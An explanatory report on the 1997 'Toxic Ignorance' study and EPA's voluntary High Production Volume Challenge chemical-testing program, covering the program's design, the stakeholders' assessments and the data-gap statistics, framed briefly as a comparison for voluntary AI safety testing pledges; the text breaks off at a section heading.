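# The 1997 "Toxic Ignorance" Report, EPA's High Production Volume Challenge, and What They Suggest About Voluntary AI Safety Testing

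## How missing safety data led to a voluntary testing program

The High Production Volume Challenge Program (the Challenge) was a voluntary program that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in October 1998 to obtain basic safety data on about 2,800 widely used industrial chemicals. Companies that made or imported the chemicals pledged to find or produce the data and to let EPA publish it. The program grew out of a report by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US advocacy group. *Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease et al., 1997) found that 71 of 100 sampled high-volume chemicals lacked, in the public record, the minimum tests needed for a first judgement of their health hazards. EPA could still use its legal power to order tests on any chemical that no company volunteered to cover. Developers of the most capable AI models now make similar pledges to test their systems for dangerous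 abilities and report what they find. The Challenge is an older example of this arrangement, and its deadlines passed long ago.

### The chemicals and the tests

A high production volume (HPV) chemical is one that companies together make in or import into the United States in amounts of at least 1 million pounds a year. EPA drew up the Challenge list from companies' production reports for 1990. The list left out polymers and, with few exceptions, inorganic substances. The reports did not cover pesticides, drugs or food additives, which fall under other laws. EPA used volume as a rough proxy for exposure, explaining in *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000) that a chemical produced in large amounts has more chances of reaching people and the environment than one produced in small amounts.

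Toxicologists distinguish a chemical's hazard, the harm it can do, from its risk, which also depends on how much of it people or wildlife are exposed to. For example, a plant makes a "closed system intermediate" inside sealed equipment and uses it up there in making something else. Such a chemical can be highly poisonous and still pose little risk as long as the equipment doesn't leak, while a mild irritant in a household cleaner may be the bigger problem. Under the Challenge, EPA required only hazard data and encouraged companies to add what they knew about exposure.

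The list of tests came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member countries agreed in 1990 on a Screening Information Data Set (SIDS), the least a government needs for a preliminary judgement of a chemical's hazards. Each kind of effect or property in the set is an endpoint. EPA counted six endpoints, four of them about health, and a laboratory could fill the health endpoints with tests like these:

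- Acute toxicity, the effect of a single dose. In the "up-and-down" procedure a technician doses rats one at a time, raising the dose after a rat survives and lowering it after one dies, and so arrives at an estimate of the lethal dose with few animals.
- Repeated-dose toxicity. Rats swallow the chemical every day for 28 days, and the laboratory then examines their blood and organs for damage.
- Reproductive and developmental toxicity. Technicians dose male and female rats before and during mating, and the females through pregnancy and the first days of nursing, then count the pregnancies and the live pups and look for abnormalities.
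- Mutagenicity, or damage to genes and chromosomes. The Ames test uses bacteria that cannot make an amino acid they need to grow. If colonies appear after exposure, the chemical has caused mutations that restored the ability.

The other two endpoints are ecotoxicity, which laboratories test on fish, water fleas and algae, and environmental fate, meaning how a chemical breaks down and where it ends up. EPA counted physical properties such as melting point and solubility as part of fate. *Toxic Ignorance* covered only health and divided it into six kinds of test. Its scores out of six therefore aren't comparable with those in EPA's papers, which also count ecotoxicity and fate.

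A regulator can use the set to sort chemicals into those that can wait, those that need more tests and those that need controls now. But the set is not a thorough examination. It contains no lifetime cancer study, for instance, and Roe and colleagues said explicitly that it usually falls short of what a proper risk assessment needs.

### Why EPA did not simply order the tests

On paper, EPA already had the power to require testing. Congress declared in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, that the companies that make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing adequate data on them. Section 4 let EPA issue a test rule, a regulation that compels companies to test a named chemical. EPA first had to make certain findings. Roe and colleagues describe the findings required in 1997, which Congress did not change until 2016.

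To require testing, EPA had to make either a risk finding or an exposure finding. A risk finding was that the chemical may present an "unreasonable risk". An exposure finding was that companies produced the chemical in major quantities and that exposure to it was either "substantial" or "significant". EPA judged substantial exposure by numbers, such as people exposed or pounds released, and significant exposure case by case, according to how much the exposure mattered. Either way, EPA also had to show that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It had to do all this separately for every chemical and for every test on that chemical.

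Critics called this a Catch-22, since EPA needed data to prove that it needed data. In 1988, a federal appeals court had made EPA's task somewhat harder in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*. The court held that when the amount of exposure was in doubt, EPA needed a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting both that some exposure occurs and that the chemical is toxic enough at that level to pose an unreasonable risk.

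The label fits the risk finding better than the exposure finding. EPA could in principle show substantial exposure without any toxicology by counting pounds and workers, and another section of TSCA let it require manufacturers to fill out a two-page form on quantities, uses, releases and worker exposure. But Roe and colleagues argued that the exposure finding also depended on hazard data. Hardly anyone monitors a chemical with no known hazard, so exposure figures tend to be missing too, and nobody can call an exposure "significant" without knowing what the chemical does. Even if the exposure finding was easier, EPA would have had to make it thousands of times, and each finding could have led to a lawsuit.

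EPA had made modest progress by then. Its database showed section 4 testing actions on 263 chemicals in twenty years. A senior EPA official gave a figure of 550 in a 1996 talk, and Roe and colleagues could not explain the gap, but either number is small beside roughly 3,000 HPV chemicals. It is less clear how much the statute was to blame. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised EPA in 1984 for starting its testing program slowly, and in 1990 it found that the program was still slow and had no overall strategy. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA, later the American Chemistry Council), maintained in 1996 that TSCA had no fundamental flaws.

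The voluntary alternative was also slow. Governments and companies had been dividing up the SIDS tests through the OECD since the start of the decade. By mid-1996 they had finished screening 99 chemicals and had another 223 in progress. About 80 new chemicals entered the process each year, and at that rate *Toxic Ignorance* estimated that the OECD's list of some 2,500 would take another 25 to 30 years.

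### EDF's campaign and the October 1998 agreement

EDF decided to press the companies directly. Its model was the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which US factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. Congress set no new limits on releases when it created the register, but reported releases fell by 44% between 1988 and 1994. Roe and colleagues credited publicity alone. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a before-and-after comparison, but they could quote several chemical executives who said the published figures had shocked them into action. They proposed using the same pressure to get untested chemicals tested.

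On July 29, 1997, Fred Krupp, EDF's executive director, wrote to the chief executives of the 100 largest US chemical manufacturers, asking each to complete basic health screening of its own HPV chemicals by January 1, 2000. Four months later EDF published the answers in a *USA Today* advertisement headlined "Santa Isn't The Only One Making Two Lists", which named eleven companies that had agreed and six that had declined. According to EDF's *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997), 80 companies had replied, so 63 had done so without committing either way. Most of the 80 accepted that the public needed more testing and disclosure, while the six that declined said existing efforts were already satisfactory. Only eleven of the 100 companies had agreed, but by December CMA had invited EDF to discuss the technical side of testing in the hope of bringing in more.

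The government took EDF's side the following spring. On April 21, 1998, the eve of Earth Day, Vice President Al Gore directed EPA to start an initiative on the public's right to know about chemicals, which EPA (1998) presented as an extension of the release register. EPA had by then done its own search of the public record, and CMA had done the same by June. Both reached conclusions close to EDF's. Also on April 21, CMA's board voted to raise the industry's pace of testing through the OECD from 25 chemicals a year to 100. Krupp responded in *EDF Applauds Clinton Administration Initiative On Chemical Testing* that the screening would still take almost two decades, and he repeated his demand that each company deal with its own products by 2000.

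The talks that followed ended in a compromise. On October 9, 1998, Gore, Krupp, EPA's administrator Carol Browner and CMA's president Fred Webber announced the Challenge at Logan airport in Boston, with the endorsement of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body. EDF had accepted a date of 2004 instead of 2000. CMA wrote in *CMA, EPA, EDF Unveil Voluntary Framework For Speeding Up Testing* (1998) that it had entered the talks wanting to keep the work shared among countries, test chemicals by family where possible, and have time to form consortia. The framework provided for all three. In exchange, the industry accepted a fixed list of chemicals, a timetable, and continuous public access to the results.

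EPA backed the bargain with a credible legal power to compel whatever companies did not do voluntarily. The White House's *Vice President Gore Announces Program to Close Gap in Public's Right-to-Know* (1998) promised that EPA would use its regulatory power if companies did not supply the information in time. Companies therefore had a concrete reason to sign up, because a chemical volunteered before December 1999 would stay out of the compulsory test rule. EPA also benefited, since it did not have to make the section 4 findings for volunteered chemicals.

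EDF's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects* gives the industry's cost estimate as $500 million to $700 million, while CMA's own release gave it as "more than $700 million". EDF's range works out to about $180,000 to $250,000 for each of the 2,800 chemicals. An earlier OECD estimate for completing one chemical's data set was $20,000 to $150,000, depending on how much testing had already been done, so the industry was either assuming very little existing data or counting costs that the OECD had not. The actual cost depended on how many studies companies already had in their files, and in October 1998 nobody had counted them.

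### One chemical's path through the program

On the day of the announcement, EPA wrote to the chief executives of more than 900 companies and invited them to become sponsors. A sponsor was a company or group of companies that pledged to supply the data on a chemical. To make the pledge, it sent EPA a letter with the chemical's name and registry number, a technical contact, and the year it would submit its plans. For example, EPA's *1990 HPV Challenge Program Chemical List* (2004) lists isobutane, a light hydrocarbon gas, under its formal name, 2-methylpropane, with a petroleum testing group of the American Petroleum Institute as the sponsor and 2000 as the year.

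The sponsor first gathered published studies and its members' unpublished ones. For each study, it wrote a "robust summary" of the aims, methods, results and conclusions, detailed enough for a specialist to judge the study without reading the original. It then compared the summaries with the SIDS endpoints and drew up a test plan for the gaps. The summaries and the plan made up the initial submission.

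Sponsors could sometimes address a gap without a new experiment. They could argue that the existing evidence was enough, or use read-across, which applies one chemical's test results to a similar, untested chemical. EPA encouraged sponsors to use read-across within a category, a group of related chemicals assessed together. The sponsor had to offer a hypothesis for why the members should behave alike, and EPA would later decide whether the evidence supported the category or more tests were needed. This approach was appealing for a gas like isobutane, which is closely related to butane and propane.

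EPA checked initial submissions only for completeness and posted them on its website, marked as not yet reviewed for adequacy. The sponsor then had to wait 120 days before starting any test. During that time EPA commented on the plan, and anyone else could too, including people who knew of a study the sponsor had missed. EPA had first announced a 90-day wait at a July 1999 meeting, according to the trade publication HBW Insight (1999).

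After the comment period, the sponsor revised its plan and ran any remaining tests under OECD guidelines. It summarised the new studies in the same way and sent EPA its final submission, a data set it declared complete. EPA wanted everything in a searchable public database, the High Production Volume Information System. EPA's 2004 progress report, *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, scheduled the first release for late 2004 or early 2005.

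EPA asked sponsors who signed up before December 26, 2000 only for summaries of their studies, and requested copies of the full studies only from companies that volunteered later. For most chemicals, the public would therefore receive the sponsor's own summary of its evidence.

### The OECD route and the deadlines

Companies could also meet the Challenge through the OECD. The International Council of Chemical Associations, a federation of trade bodies, had started an initiative to test and assess 1,000 chemicals by the end of 2004. EPA counted any HPV chemical in that initiative as sponsored. Shell Chemicals began sponsoring ethylene oxide, which EPA listed as oxirane, this way in 1999.

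On this route, the company had to find an OECD member country willing to back the chemical. Together they prepared the SIDS data, an initial assessment of what the data meant, and some information on exposure. Representatives of the member countries then met to agree on the hazard assessment. EPA required less of its direct sponsors, who had to submit data but not interpret it. However, the OECD route was less open to the U.S. public, because the plans and summaries did not go to EPA for posting on the Challenge website. EPA tracked progress by counting the chemicals that had reached an OECD meeting.

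Companies had until December 1, 1999 to volunteer chemicals, after a first round that closed on March 15. According to the program history in an appendix to EPA's 2004 report, sponsors were to finish any new testing by the end of 2004, and all data were to be public by the end of 2005. A timeline in the body of the report instead lists the last test plans as due at the end of 2004 and the data at the end of 2005. Test results delivered in mid-2005 would therefore have missed the appendix's deadline but met the timeline's.

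The date for the mandatory rule slipped first. In late 1998, EDF wrote in *New $500 million chemical testing program* that it expected EPA to issue the rule in December 1999. EPA kept accepting ordinary pledges for another year and proposed its first rule on December 26, 2000, for 37 orphan chemicals (eligible HPV chemicals that no company had sponsored). Because the Challenge imposed no legal duty, a test rule was also EPA's main way to compel a sponsor that broke its pledge, and issuing one still required EPA to make the section 4 findings.

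### The animal-welfare conditions of October 1999

Animal-protection groups objected to the program almost from the start. The SIDS health tests use live animals, except for the mutation tests, which laboratories can run on bacteria or cells in a dish. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) calculated in *Questions and Answers* that the original plan could have required up to seven animal tests per chemical and killed more than 1 million rodents and rabbits. The estimate is an upper bound because it assumes companies would start with little usable data. PETA campaigned publicly against the Challenge for most of the program's first year.

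On October 14, 1999, Susan Wayland, a deputy assistant administrator at EPA, sent all participating companies a letter with ten principles, reproduced in full in EPA's *Letters to Manufacturers/Importers* (1999). Before testing, companies were to analyse existing data qualitatively, without a "rote checklist approach", and could conclude from everything known about a chemical, including human experience, that an endpoint needed no test. They were to make the most of chemical categories and of structure-activity relationships, which are predictions of a chemical's effects from its molecular structure. For substances that the Food and Drug Administration recognised as safe for some use, they were to consider whether the evidence for that judgement made further animal tests unnecessary.

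Other principles limited or delayed testing. Sponsors were not to run toxicity tests on land organisms, and generally not to run new skin tests. They were to prefer cell and bacterial tests for genetic damage. Closed system intermediates were exempt from reproductive and sub-chronic tests (repeated dosing over weeks or months), and any other testing of them had to wait until 2003. Animal testing of individual chemicals had to wait until November 2001, in the hope that validated non-animal methods would be available by then. Two federal health research bodies committed at least $1.5 million for 2000 and $3 million for 2001 to developing such methods, and EPA added $250,000. The 120-day wait before testing was also one of the ten principles.

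One principle reduced companies' legal risk in submitting old studies. TSCA requires a company to tell EPA when it learns that a chemical presents a substantial risk, so a sponsor that submitted an old unpublished study might be admitting that it should have reported it years before. EPA promised to treat studies already in certain listed databases as known to the agency, and to limit liability for other studies on the terms of an earlier audit program.

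The conditions saved animals, but they also changed sponsors' incentives. A company that placed its chemical in a category could begin testing as soon as its 120 days were up, while one that treated the same chemical on its own had to wait until late 2001, leaving about three years before the end of 2004. Read-across, already cheaper, was now also quicker. And because sponsors could declare an endpoint covered based on the whole of the evidence, much depended on how closely EPA and outside reviewers checked that judgement.

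PETA ended its campaign that October in return for the new provisions. It later complained, in comments on EPA's proposed test rule, that the agency had failed to carry out some of them. It also raised its objections with the companies and consortia planning the tests.

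## Three views of the voluntary program

The parties that bargained over the Challenge in 1998 and 1999 later judged it very differently. The American Chemistry Council (ACC), which had negotiated as CMA, cited the program as proof that companies would supply safety data without a legal order. EDF and Congress's auditors valued the data but argued that EPA had no way to get the rest of it. PETA doubted that so much data had been missing. EPA mostly agreed with the industry but had reservations about unfinished work.

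### The industry's case, and how far EPA shared it

Michael Walls, ACC's managing director for regulatory and technical affairs, made the industry's case at a Senate hearing on August 2, 2006. The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Toxic Substances Control Act and the Chemicals Management Program at EPA* (2009), includes his spoken and written statements. He wrote that the Challenge had provided "more hazard information, on more chemicals, faster" than any other program EPA had set up. More than 300 manufacturers had volunteered to cover 2,222 chemicals, and he told the senators that they had responded to public concern "even without a regulatory mandate".

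Walls argued that voluntary programs often produce information faster, or with less burden, than a mandate would. The argument about speed depends on the section 4 findings, which EPA could skip when a company volunteered. The company could also choose the cheapest sound way to fill each gap. In *Testimony of James B. Gulliford*, Gulliford (2006), EPA's assistant administrator for toxic substances, said that because EPA coordinated the Challenge with the international testing effort, more companies took part and US manufacturers did not carry the whole cost.

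Walls also argued that companies had long known more than the public record suggested. He said the industry had brought forward "a considerable amount of information resident in company files", and in written answers after the hearing he counted summaries of more than 11,000 human health studies. ACC's assistant general counsel argued more broadly in *Open secrets* (Conrad, 2006) that numerous mechanisms, including several federal laws, already ensured that the public could learn about chemical hazards. If most of the studies existed, the problem in 1997 was largely a failure to publish, which is much cheaper to fix than a failure to test.

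This contradicts *Toxic Ignorance* less than it seems to. Roe and colleagues counted what the public could find, so a good study that a company kept in its files counted as missing. In *High Hopes, Low Marks*, Denison (2007), EDF's senior scientist on the program, accused ACC of claiming that there "never really was" any toxic ignorance, but that wording is his paraphrase of several ACC papers and talks. Walls's testimony was more measured.

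Walls measured progress on the gap by weight, writing that EPA now had hazard data for some 93 percent of the chemicals in commerce by volume. He also objected to critics' figures for the number of chemicals on the market. The official inventory had more than 80,000 entries, but it was a historical list, and only about 9,000 chemicals other than polymers were in commerce above 10,000 pounds a year. By his figures, the sponsored chemicals were roughly a quarter of that market by number and nearly all of it by weight. In March 2005, the industry announced an Extended HPV Program for chemicals that had become high-volume since 1990. It invited sponsors for 574 more chemicals and also asked for information on use and exposure.

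Walls was less consistent about what the data could be used for. In *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation* (Black 2005), he said the Challenge assured EPA of "adequate information on which to base current risk management decisions". A year later he told the Senate that the data were always meant for screening and were not a complete set. Denison thought ACC could not make both claims.

ACC accepted some mandatory rules. According to CRE's *American Chemistry Council Identifies Serious Deficiencies in EPA's HPV Rulemaking* (2001), a notice on a regulatory advocacy group's website, ACC strongly supported the voluntary program while attacking EPA's proposed test rule for orphan chemicals. But in August 2006 it welcomed a different rule for 243 orphans, as eNewsUSA's *ACC Supports HPV Chemical Information Collection Rule* (2006) reported. The two positions are consistent because the 2006 rule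 only required companies to submit unpublished studies and exposure figures, while the test rule would have required new experiments. Walls and EPA's Charles Auer also told Black that some chemicals had no sponsor because some US manufacturers would pay for data only if foreign competitors selling the same chemical in the United States shared the cost, and the competitors would not. A test rule solves that problem because it binds every producer and importer.

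EPA shared the industry's view of participation and speed. In its progress report that December, EPA (2004) praised "extensive voluntary participation" by more than 400 companies, which had agreed to sponsor over 2,200 chemicals. A spokeswoman later told the news agency UPI, in a story that Energy Daily carried, that the Challenge was "a really successful program that can stand on its own". She also acknowledged that EPA could not punish companies based on its findings.

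But EPA acknowledged that work remained. Auer, who directed the office that ran the program, called the orphans "unfinished business" and said EPA would use the data to decide which chemicals needed more information or controls. Gulliford testified that EPA was still reviewing the data on about 1,700 chemicals for that purpose. He also said TSCA gave EPA the tools it needed, and Walls called the statute sound. ACC later changed its position. Its president told a Senate subcommittee in *It's Time to Modernize TSCA* (Dooley, 2011) that the industry supported updating the law, a view compatible with thinking the Challenge worked.

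### EDF and GAO: a real advance without enforcement

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, praised the Challenge but objected to the law that had made it necessary. John Stephenson, who directed GAO's environmental work, described the program to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works as "a laudable effort". GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) concluded that TSCA generally left EPA, rather than the companies, with the costly and slow work of obtaining data. The Challenge eased that burden only where companies agreed to help, and they had not agreed to cover about 300 of the chemicals.

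GAO also doubted that the data would lead to action. EPA could restrict a chemical only by proving an unreasonable risk with substantial evidence, a standard its officials found difficult to meet. Screening results might help EPA choose which chemicals to examine next without being enough to regulate any of them. Lynn Goldman, who had helped bring the parties together when she worked at EPA, made the same point to the senators, saying that she strongly supported the program but that "it is only screening data".

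GAO's proposed remedy was fairly modest. Stephenson recommended that Congress consider letting EPA require test data based on a chemical's substantial production volume and the need for testing, without first having to prove exposure or risk. For chemicals EPA had picked because of their volume, that would leave little to dispute except whether the data were really missing. ACC answered that EPA already had enough authority. Senators Frank Lautenberg and James Jeffords put a stronger version in a 2005 bill, which EDF supported and ACC opposed. GAO's lead analyst, David Bennett, told Black that it was too early to say how the Challenge itself would turn out, since EPA had not yet received everything the industry had promised.

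EDF had a more direct stake because it had helped design the program. Denison conceded most of the industry's claim about speed, agreeing that the Challenge was making basic hazard data public for more chemicals, and in much less time, than any earlier effort. He argued that the program was fast because it was voluntary, which also meant that EPA could do very little about a company that stayed out, delivered late or delivered poor work.

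A test rule, which was slow, was EPA's only way to compel the maker of an orphan chemical to test it. Sponsors received public praise from EPA when they signed up and faced no penalty if they missed their deadlines. EPA could criticise their test plans and publish its opinion of their final data, but it could not make them change the plans or fix the problems. Every sponsor also had a financial reason to rely on old studies or read-across instead of new tests. Denison thought someone other than the sponsor therefore had to decide when those methods were good enough, though he did not think the incentive made them wrong.

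### From "incredibly successful" to a D

In June 2004 EDF, then called Environmental Defense, was still praising the program. Its *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004) quotes Denison as saying that the Challenge as a whole "has been incredibly successful". He was frustrated with the holdouts, though, and EDF published a list of "deadbeat dad" companies that made high-volume chemicals but had not sponsored them. Koppers Industries had the most unsponsored chemicals, with 13, followed by United States Steel with 10 and BASF and Dow with eight each. Some companies on the list had sponsored other chemicals.

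Karen Florini, a senior attorney at EDF, was less enthusiastic about the program by the end of 2005. She told Black that it was "clearly valuable; it's just limited", and regretted that EPA had still not released the database. In July 2007, EDF published Denison's final report card, which gave the chemical industry an overall D and EPA a C-minus (EDF 2007).

| Who | What Denison graded | Grade |
|---|---|---|
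| Chemical industry | Sponsoring HPV chemicals | B+ |
| Chemical industry | Making initial submissions | B- |
| Chemical industry | Making final submissions | F |
| Chemical industry | Quality of initial submissions | C+ |
| Chemical industry | Providing public access to information | F |
| EPA | Issuing test rules for orphans | D |
| EPA | Reviewing initial submissions | B- |
| EPA | Providing public access to information | C- |

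The table helps to explain the change. In mid-2004 the deadline for final data was still six months away, and EDF could mostly judge whether companies had made promises. Most had, and Denison still gave them a B-plus for that in 2007. By then he could also judge what companies and EPA had delivered. Final data sets for about half of the sponsored chemicals were two and a half years late, EPA had fallen behind on its reviews, and it had issued test rules for only a handful of orphans. The average grade EDF's reviewers gave initial submissions had fallen from a B-plus in 2001 to a C-minus in 2006. EPA had also begun checking data sets that sponsors had declared complete, and had found gaps in some.

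ACC's publicity sharpened the disagreement. Denison thought the industry had real achievements to cite but had instead announced that the job was done. He rebutted that claim in the last part of his report.

The grades are EDF's own judgement and need some care. Denison graded the counts on a school scale, so a 51 percent rate of final submissions earned an F. The quality grade came from the marks two toxicologists gave each plan they reviewed for EDF. Denison would have failed EPA on test rules too, but he raised that grade because the law made the agency's task so hard. A plain average of the industry's five grades is about a C-minus, so the overall D gives extra weight to the two Fs.

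Denison ended with lessons for anyone designing a voluntary program of this kind:

- Sponsors will rely heavily on alternatives to new tests if the rules allow it. They should have to report the results of every method they used. Otherwise a company could submit a computer prediction when it clears the chemical and run the real test only when it doesn't.
- Experts and the public should review both the first plan and the final data. Early review lets sponsors correct mistakes before they run their tests.
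- Sponsors should answer all comments in writing. Many had not, and outsiders couldn't tell whether their criticism had changed anything.
- The public should have full access to the submissions. Companies have an obvious interest in their chemicals looking safe, and the chance that anyone might check their work makes it more credible, even if few people do.
- Government and industry should publish a running count of progress. The industry abandoned its tracking website, EPA published only occasional status reports, and EDF ended up keeping the count in a spreadsheet of its own.
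- EPA should have built the database at the start. It began in earnest in mid-2004, by which time sponsors had been sending in results for years in formats that nobody could easily search or compare.

Most of these lessons would make a voluntary program easier for outsiders to check, but none would give EPA power over a company that refused to join. EDF looked to Congress and the Lautenberg–Jeffords bill for that power.

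### The animal-protection case

PETA's staff agreed with the industry about the size of the data gap and with EDF about the lack of enforcement, but they concluded that companies had tested too much. In *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals* (2012), Bishop, Manuppello and two colleagues, all at PETA, described the Challenge as a response to a "perceived gap". They cited an earlier finding that EDF and EPA had overlooked many databases of toxicology results. EPA had pointed sponsors to those databases in its October 1999 letter. Sponsors filled most of the endpoints that called for animal data with existing studies or read-across from related chemicals, and Bishop and colleagues saw this as a sharp contrast with the shortage EDF and EPA had reported.

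How much was known before the Challenge depends heavily on how one counts read-across. If a laboratory tested butane years ago and a sponsor now uses the result for isobutane, the butane study is not new, but the argument that it also applies to isobutane may be. Denison's reply to the industry on this point applies equally to PETA. He argued that sponsors had produced nearly all of their estimates in response to the Challenge, so the estimates were not evidence that the knowledge already existed.

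The groups also objected to the checklist itself. A sponsor that fills in every endpoint just because it is listed may kill animals to learn something that nobody will use. The clearest example is butyllithium, which reacts so violently with air, moisture and living tissue that its sponsor, FMC, argued that dosing animals would be cruel and scientifically meaningless. EPA agreed that testing wasn't feasible. In less extreme cases too, Bishop and colleagues wanted sponsors to consider what a chemical's properties, uses and existing results already implied before ordering a test. They argued that this would also make risk assessment more relevant to humans.

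ACC made a similar argument about a separate EPA program on children's exposure, when Walls said that a single set of tests for every chemical would be costly and "wasteful of laboratory animals". Skipping tests saves companies money, so they had a financial reason to favor this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

However, PETA could not rely on the industry to follow through. EPA told sponsors that some of their proposed animal tests were unnecessary or could be replaced by a method using fewer animals, but some sponsors ran the original tests anyway. Bishop and colleagues attribute this partly to the program being voluntary. EPA could not stop unnecessary tests or require missing ones.

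Goldman argued briefly against PETA's position at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works. The chairman, James Inhofe, asked her whether more aggressive testing would mean using more laboratory animals, and later cited a PETA figure of about 9,000 animals per chemical. Answering another senator, Goldman said her research group was finding many industrial chemicals in the umbilical cord blood of newborns, and that for most of them the scientific literature had nothing on the effects on children. She called the 9,000 figure a gross exaggeration, and Inhofe agreed. "I don't think children should be our test species for chemicals," she said. PETA's case is strongest for chemicals whose test results scientists can already predict. Goldman was worried about the rest, and the two sides disagree about how many of those there are.

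### Four questions of fact

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how many animals a piece of information is worth. But much of it depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

- How much data was missing? EDF counted what the public could find, while ACC and PETA pointed to company files and overlooked databases. If most of the results already existed, companies mainly had to publish them. If not, they had a great deal of testing to do.
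- How many pledges did companies keep? In August 2006 Gulliford testified that companies had submitted data for over 97 percent of Challenge chemicals. Eleven months later Denison could find final submissions for only about half. Both can be right if Gulliford was counting initial submissions.
- How good was the data? The industry treated old studies and read-across as sound evidence, PETA wanted sponsors to use them more, and EDF thought sponsors had stretched them too far.
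- Would legal requirements have done better? The answer depends on which law one has in mind. EPA's test rules under section 4 are one comparison, and GAO's proposal for easier test rules is another. A third is a general duty to supply safety data as a condition of selling a chemical, which the European Union had just adopted when Denison handed out his grades.

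## How much safety data was missing in 1997

Between 1984 and 1998, a National Research Council (NRC) committee, EDF, EPA and the chemical industry's trade body each estimated the share of high-volume chemicals that lacked adequate basic safety data. Their estimates ranged from 53% to 93%. Much of the spread comes from differences in which chemicals each group examined, where it searched and what it accepted as data.

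### The National Research Council's estimate of 1984

The NRC, the research arm of the US National Academies, spent four years studying how much safety data was missing. Its committee listed pesticides, drugs, food additives, cosmetic ingredients and other chemicals in commerce, and drew a sample from the lists. *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap* (Applegate and Baer, 2006), a paper for a think tank of legal scholars, reproduces the results. The lists included 12,860 chemicals made in amounts above 1 million pounds a year, and the committee estimated that 78% of them lacked even minimal toxicity information.

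The committee also assessed the quality of existing tests. According to the National Academies' *Data Evaluation* chapter, the committee chose 100 substances that already had minimal data and compiled a dossier on each. From a list of 33 types of test, members picked the ones each substance needed, given its uses and how people were exposed to it. They then searched the literature for those tests and compared each study with a reference protocol, a standard description of how to run that test. All 100 substances either lacked some information or had some from studies that fell short of the protocols. According to Roe and colleagues, only about a quarter of published tests met the protocols or satisfied the committee's experts.

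*Toxic Ignorance* described its sample of 100 chemicals as the same size as the NRC's. But the NRC's 78% figure can't come from its 100 substances, because the committee chose only substances that had minimal data. The figure must come from the NRC's wider sample.

*Toxic Ignorance* also reported "no significant improvement" since 1984. The share of high-volume chemicals missing minimum data was 78% in the NRC's study and 71% in EDF's, but comparing these figures tells us little about whether testing had improved. The NRC's list of chemicals was more than four times as long as EDF's list of about 3,000, and the two groups defined minimum data differently.

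### How EDF scored its 100 chemicals

Roe and colleagues started with EPA's list of HPV chemicals and kept only those already covered by at least one of seven federal or four California laws, such as the Clean Air Act. They then drew 100 at random from the 486 that remained. They expected these chemicals to be better studied than other HPV chemicals, since regulators seldom focus on untested chemicals.

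"Toxic Ignorance" then searched four public databases for reported tests of each chemical. Two were reference works on toxic substances, and two, Toxline and Medline, were indexes of scientific literature. The search covered six health categories, which were the four health endpoints of the SIDS set with reproductive and developmental toxicity scored separately and genetic damage split into tests in a dish and tests in live animals. The report accepted 72 kinds of test in all, and a chemical passed only if it had at least one suitable test in every category.

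Suppose the databases listed a lethal-dose study of a solvent, a 28-day rat study, a birth-defects study and both kinds of genetic test, but nothing on fertility. The solvent would score five out of six and fail, just like a chemical with no data at all. But even a badly run fertility study would let it pass, because Roe and colleagues did not check the studies' quality.

Of the 100 chemicals, 71 failed, which Roe and colleagues rounded up to "nearly 75%" in the summary. The public record was much more complete for quick tests than for long ones. More than 90% of the chemicals had some test of acute toxicity, usually of the lethal dose, but Roe and colleagues could find no reproductive test for 53%, no cancer test for 63% and no test of harm to the nervous system for 67%. Cancer and nervous-system tests are not part of the SIDS set, so those gaps did not affect the scores. The 53 chemicals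 with no reproductive test could not pass, and they made up most of the failures.

### What a sample of 100 can show

A different random draw of 100 from the 486 chemicals would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error of the sampled proportion, 0.71, is the square root of 0.71 × 0.29 / 100, or about 0.045. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 percentage points, in each direction, from about 62% to 80%. Because EDF sampled a fifth of the whole group, the range narrows to about 63% to 79%.

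This range accounts only for random sampling error, and only among the 486 regulated chemicals. Roe and colleagues applied the 71% to all 3,000 or so HPV chemicals, arguing that the others were probably less well tested. The sample can't confirm that, but EPA's later count of the full list gives it some support.

The range also doesn't account for errors in the search. Roe and colleagues searched Medline only from 1992 onward, to avoid repeating the work for each earlier period, and took only English-language entries from the two literature indexes. They left out a database of reports that companies had filed with EPA about substantial risks because many of its records were unclear or had the wrong chemical number, though they checked that including it would not change the number of failures. They also rejected the safety data sheets that manufacturers write for customers, because different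 makers described the same chemical differently and cited no studies. PETA's staff later complained that EDF had overlooked many databases. The complaint has some basis, but EDF had considered several of the sources it left out.

### Were the chemicals people meet better tested?

The 71% might include many chemicals that hardly anyone encounters, so Roe and colleagues looked separately at two groups. Of 47 chemicals in the sample that factories had reported releasing into the environment, 51% failed. Of 42 chemicals that EPA's ranking system rated as having medium or high potential for human exposure because they persist in the environment or build up in living things, 57% failed. "Toxic Ignorance" concluded that the chemicals people were especially likely to encounter had not been tested significantly more than others.

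But the figures in *Toxic Ignorance* suggest that chemicals in both groups failed less often than the rest of the sample. Both percentages work out to 24 chemicals. Among the 47 released chemicals, that is 51%, which means 47 of the other 53 failed, or 89%. In the exposure group, 57% failed, compared with 81% of the other 58 chemicals. Because the groups are small, that 24-point gap has a wide margin of error, from roughly 6 to 42 points, but it is unlikely to be chance. The gap for released chemicals is larger, at about 38 points.

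Regulators and companies knew more about the chemicals that mattered most for exposure, partly because a chemical was generally added to the register of releases after someone had found evidence of harm. But even in these better-studied groups, about half the chemicals lacked a complete set of public screening tests, so a chemical known to cause one kind of harm may not have been tested for others.

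### The check by Dow and DuPont

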